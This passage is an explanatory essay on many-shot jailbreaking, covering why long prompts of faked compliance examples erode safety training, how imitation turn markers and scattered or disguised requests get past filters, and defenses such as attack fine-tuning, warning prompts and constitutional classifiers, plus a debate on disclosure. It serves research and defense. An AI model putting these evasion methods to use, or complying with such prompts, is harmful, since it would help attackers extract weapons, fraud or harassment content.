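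Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as if it starts with a probability for each kind of text it might be continuing and updates these probabilities with every example in the prompt. Safety training could then either lower the starting probability of harmful text or damage the model's knowledge of what such text looks like. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and found that the tuning had lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior, but that enough examples still brought the behavior back.

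They don't claim to have proved that language models reason this way. On seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, their formula, two power laws and a logistic curve all fit about equally well, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. So a good fit isn't enough to show which account is right.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, repeated the personality tests on small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They found an S-shaped curve, in which the model's behavior changes slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Their formula adds up evidence, with each new example counting for less than the one before:

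log odds of the harmful answer = b + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the starting log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount for repetition (not the same as the α in the power law). The formula predicted the number of examples at which the harmful answer became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual values.

This sudden change is consistent with the smooth power law. In the invented example, the probability is 0.03 percent at one shot, 61 percent at 256 and 88 percent at 4,096. These values also form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of shots. The two formulas can give similar results over the range that researchers have tested but different results for very long prompts.

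Other results suggest that in-context learning is only part of the explanation. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), which covers prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, reports that long prompts could weaken safety training even when they contained no harmful examples, and that prompts full of harmful examples sometimes failed to do so. Length itself may contribute, perhaps for reasons related to the drift that Bashkansky studied with Li and colleagues.

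It is also unclear what a model learns from the examples. If it learned to do whatever the user asks, examples of an assistant complying with harmless requests should make it more likely to comply with harmful ones, just as harmful examples do. *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?* describes tests of this on four models. Mixing in harmless examples made some models comply with harmful requests more often and others less often.

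### Larger models learned the harmful pattern faster

Anil and colleagues ran the attack on models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger models tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and their curves were steeper (larger α). One would expect this if in-context learning is responsible, since larger models are often better at it. The trend is also worrying because larger models are generally more capable and could do more harm once jailbroken.

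The pattern may not hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers fitted a formula in which size changes only the floor of the curve, not the exponent. The formula worked well for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for a set of school math problems, but it failed on the psychopathy questions. So on some harmless tasks, a larger model may start out ahead without learning any faster from the prompt.

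### What standard safety training changed

All five models had already gone through some fine-tuning, so the obvious response was to do more of it. Anil and colleagues tested whether this would help by running the attack on snapshots of a model taken at different points during training. The two standard methods are supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers measured insults under both and deceptive requests under reinforcement learning.

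Both methods raised the starting point of the curve, making a harmful answer less likely when the prompt had few or no examples. But they didn't flatten the curve, so each additional example still weakened the model's resistance at about the same rate. The floor K didn't move noticeably either. This is the study's most important result, because it means that with more of the same training, the attack needs a longer prompt but still works.

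In the invented example, suppose training doubles C from 8 to 16. At 64 shots, the typical probability of the harmful answer falls from 37 percent to 14 percent, but an attacker can get back to 37 percent by using 256 shots, four times as many. If training instead left C at 8 and cut α from one half to one quarter, reaching 37 percent would take 4,096 shots instead of 64. Raising the floor, K, to 1 would help even more, because the typical probability could then never go above 37 percent, however long the prompt.

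The longer prompt can still be an obstacle, because the attack fails if the model's context window is too small to hold the required number of shots. The researchers acknowledge that a higher starting point might therefore be enough to protect models with limited windows. But developers keep enlarging the windows. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million gives an attacker 250 times as much room, which in the example would cancel out almost a sixteenfold increase in C.

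Reinforcement learning can change a model's effective temperature, which is how strongly it favors its most likely words. This alone would shift the measured probabilities, so the researchers tested whether it explained the higher starting point. When they varied the temperature directly, the starting point moved much less than it had during training.

Arora and colleagues' account fits this result well, since a lower prior would delay harmful behavior without preventing it. But their experiments also suggest that safety training may fail partly because there is too little of it. In small models trained on artificial data, light fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, while heavier fine-tuning also weakened the model's knowledge of the unwanted patterns. Larger models needed more fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues suggest that companies may use too little computing power for fine-tuning, compared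 with the original training, to remove what a model has learned. Anil and colleagues leave open the possibility that a different kind of fine-tuning would work better, though training on examples of the attack itself had the same problem as standard training.

### How far the results reach

The models in the study date from 2023, and companies have replaced them several times since. The later experiments show that the effect wasn't limited to that generation, but they mostly used open models, many of them small. These results don't show how often a current commercial model would fail, especially one whose developer also screens prompts before they reach the model.

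A fitted curve also may not hold outside the range of the data. The longest prompts for harmful requests filled about 7 percent of a million-token window. Beyond that, the curve might continue, level off at a value too low to show up in the data, or break down because the model handles very long texts badly. Arora and colleagues saw many models get worse near the end of their context windows, so they discarded the last tenth of each window. The claim that standard training fails at every length is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one given how steady the slopes were.

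Outsiders can't easily check the training result either. It depends on snapshots of Anthropic's unreleased models, and the company kept the code and most of the data private.

### Bashkansky's part in the study

Bashkansky is the fourteenth author. In the April 2024 preprint, Anil and colleagues list her affiliations as Harvard and Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley. Anil conceived and led the project and ran its core experiments. Bashkansky, Rylan Schaeffer and Samuel Svenningsen ran the experiments on the models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Anil and colleagues credit her with no other work, so other people did the work on the power law and safety training.

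Schaeffer, who was then at Stanford, writes on his website, in *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, that he ran evaluations on open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral and helped Anil respond to reviewers. He calls himself "very much a middle author". This could mean that Bashkansky and Svenningsen handled GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but neither his account nor the preprint includes this detail. Together, the three produced the study's main evidence that the weakness wasn't limited to Anthropic's models.

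## Defending against long-prompt attacks and disclosing them

After standard safety training, attackers needed longer prompts, but each added example still helped about as much as before. Anil and colleagues therefore looked for a defense that would make each added example help less, or limit how effective the attack could become, without making the model less useful.

### A shorter context window

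The surest defense is to refuse long prompts, since the attack depends on them. Anil and colleagues rejected this because honest users would lose the benefits of a long context window. A safe limit is also hard to choose, because combining the attack with other jailbreaks reduced the number of examples it needed.

### Fine-tuning on the attack

A developer can also train the model on examples of the attack so that it learns to refuse. Anil and colleagues tried this with both standard methods. For supervised learning, they built a dataset of harmless replies to attacks of up to ten shots. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the usual safety prompts with attacks of up to ten shots and penalized a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family whenever it complied.

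Both methods made the attack less likely to work with few or no examples, but its chance of success still rose about as steeply as before when examples were added. When they announced the study, Anil and colleagues said the training "merely delayed the jailbreak". In the reinforcement learning runs, including the attack in up to half of the training prompts made no real difference.

A year later, Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, the third author of the original study, got a better result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They fine-tuned Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks of up to 65 shots that ended with the assistant refusing or answering politely. The rest, included to protect the model's normal abilities, were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that it could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt.

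They combined this training with input sanitization. Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins, and a company that hosts a model can delete those markers from user input. An attacker then has to use imitations, so half of the attacks in the training data used imitation markers.

The table gives the percentage of inappropriate replies to the longest attacks, which had up to 48 shots. Each figure is the average of two AI judges' ratings.

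| Test set | No defense | Markers deleted | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

After fine-tuning, extra examples also stopped helping the attacker on three of the four sets. On the first set they still helped a little, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start working again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens.

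Deleting the markers seems almost enough against harmful requests, but Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model was too small to understand the imitations. When Anil and colleagues changed the speakers' labels in attacks on Claude 2.0, the slope stayed the same and the attack seemed to become more effective. Larger models would probably benefit less from this defense.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tested how the fine-tuning affected harmless uses. The fine-tuned model refused fewer requests that only sounded dangerous than the original did. It learned from examples as well as before, and its score on a conversation benchmark fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73. But in long, friendly chats, both judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model explained things and made lists less often.

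Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues failed because their training data included imitation markers. Prompt length could also explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths covered in training. Their result shows that a small model can learn to resist attacks no longer than those it trained on, but a model with a million-token window needs to resist much longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might achieve this, though it would take more computing power.

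### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Adding text to the user's prompt takes fewer resources because it leaves the model unchanged. One version places examples of refusals before the prompt to try to teach the model in context to refuse. Anil and colleagues used 20 harmful questions that Claude 2.0 had refused to answer. Against 205-shot attacks, this reduced the share of harmful answers only from 61 percent to 54 percent. The attacker's examples outnumbered the refusals about ten to one, and the researchers thought it impractical to lengthen the defense to match each attack.

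The other version puts a warning paragraph before the prompt and a one-sentence reminder after it. The warning tells Claude 2.0 that the question may be harmless or an attempt to trick it, and that it should consider the intent before answering. With both in place, the attack's success rate fell from 61 percent to 2 percent at 205 shots and stayed low at every shorter length the researchers tried. The reminder may matter most, because the model reads it after all the attacker's examples, but they didn't test the two parts separately.

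Anil and colleagues describe the test questions as deceptive requests in the main text but as 256 questions from all the harm categories in the appendix. The appendix is probably right. At 205 shots without a defense, the four categories had averaged 59 percent, while deceptive requests alone had reached 73 percent.

This is the largest improvement in the study, but also one of the least tested. The researchers left to future work whether the warning made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would score even better. They also didn't report any attempt to adapt the attack to the warning, as a real attacker would.

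### Filters around the model

Anthropic has since put much of its effort into classifiers, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. One classifier reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the chatbot produces it and can cut it off partway through.

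They name many-shot jailbreaking as one of the attacks that the output classifier counters. Hundreds of examples in a prompt may get the chatbot to answer, but they can't affect the classifier, because its only input is the answer.

In the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to break the system for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful requests in a field, and try it on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had extracted answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which was not part of this test, refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. It increased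 refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues introduced the next generation of classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They report that attackers had beaten the older system by scattering a harmful request through a longer text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. Their new classifier reads the answer together with the conversation. This makes disguises easier to spot, but it also exposes the filter to the attacker's text, which the older filter never saw.

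To save money, they first check every conversation with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. It needed about a fortieth of the computing power of their first version of the new classifier.

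Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on this system and found one serious weakness, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The older system had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers on recorded jailbreaks. The comparison therefore didn't test attacks as long as the longest in the 2024 study, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. The filters in both papers covered only weapons-related content, so they wouldn't have stopped the insults or discriminatory answers that many-shot prompts drew from Claude 2.0.

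### How well companies protected their models in 2026

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared four companies' safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques. They tested 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 that an experienced attacker chose. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the cost estimate for the two strongest models.

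| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. They recommend that other developers filter prompts and answers and also monitor the model's reasoning and internal activity.

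One of the 67 techniques, few-shot priming, uses invented examples of the assistant complying. It is similar to many-shot jailbreaking but uses fewer examples, and a model that resists it, as Claude 2.0 mostly did, may still comply after hundreds of examples. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, although these can work best against well-protected models.

Claude Fable 5's clean result also came soon after a failure. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak involving cybersecurity. Anthropic suspended it for everyone, addressed the problem, and restored access on 1 July. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later.

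In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A filter that lets through one attack in many thousands may be acceptable for one model but too weak for a more capable one.

### The decision to publish

Anthropic made many-shot jailbreaking public on 2 April 2024. Before then, it had met with many other language model developers to explain the attack and the defenses it had tried, and had confidentially told academic researchers. It didn't say how much notice the other companies had received. It had also added some defenses to its own systems but didn't say which ones, so outsiders can't tell whether they included the warning that had worked so well on Claude 2.0.

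Its case for publishing rests on three premises:

1. Others would soon discover the attack anyway.
2. The models of the time could do only limited harm.
3. Open knowledge would speed up repairs.

Anil and colleagues concluded from these that the benefits of disclosing new jailbreaks "currently outweigh" the risk that attackers will use them. One objection is that attackers also learn from publication, and the study reported roughly how many examples they would need.

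Others were very likely to rediscover the attack, since it simply extends a known method to longer prompts. That makes secrecy less valuable, but it does not show that publication was harmless. Publication probably gave skilled attackers a head start of months and gave the method to others who might never have found it.

Anthropic's claim about limited harm was only that the models of 2024 didn't yet pose truly catastrophic risks, which didn't rule out harms such as fraud and harassment. The claim was reasonable at the time but soon became much weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says a model first matched its experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, the year of the disclosure. Later models beat the experts by up to 60 percent on those questions and by up to 90 percent at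 solving problems with laboratory experiments.

By late 2026, the premise that a jailbroken model can do only limited harm no longer holds for the leading models. Fable 5's suspension and Anthropic's pause on releases would make little sense if it did. Companies have largely stopped relying on the premise too. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes how they now base their safety claims on safeguards. Its author judges some companies' misuse protections adequate when switched on, and others opaque and dubious.

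A published attack remains available when more dangerous models arrive. The argument for publishing in April 2024 therefore required that the models of the time be fairly harmless and that developers fix the weakness before more dangerous ones appeared. It depends heavily on whether publication speeds up repairs.

The evidence for that is mixed. The academic work on why the attack succeeds drew on the published study, and Ackerman and Panickssery built their defense on it. But Panickssery already knew about the attack, and Anthropic's own staff developed the classifiers. Other companies could have started repairs after the private briefings. FAR.AI also traced every weakness it found to a known kind of attack for which defenses already existed, which suggests that publicity isn't enough.

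Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from published papers, code and online forums, as an attacker could. They rewrote them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts already in circulation. Publication helps developers block a particular prompt, but the idea behind it can remain useful to attackers for much longer.

Anthropic's decision was reasonable for 2024, mainly because the attack was so easy to rediscover. That argument would be much weaker for an equally effective but less obvious attack on a leading model today. FAR.AI was more cautious in 2026. It sent the companies a full report before publication, released a version without the operational details, and offers the full text on request to governments, developers and established security researchers. Withholding details works for a complicated combination of techniques, but it would have done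 little for many-shot jailbreaking, which anyone can reconstruct from a one-sentence description.
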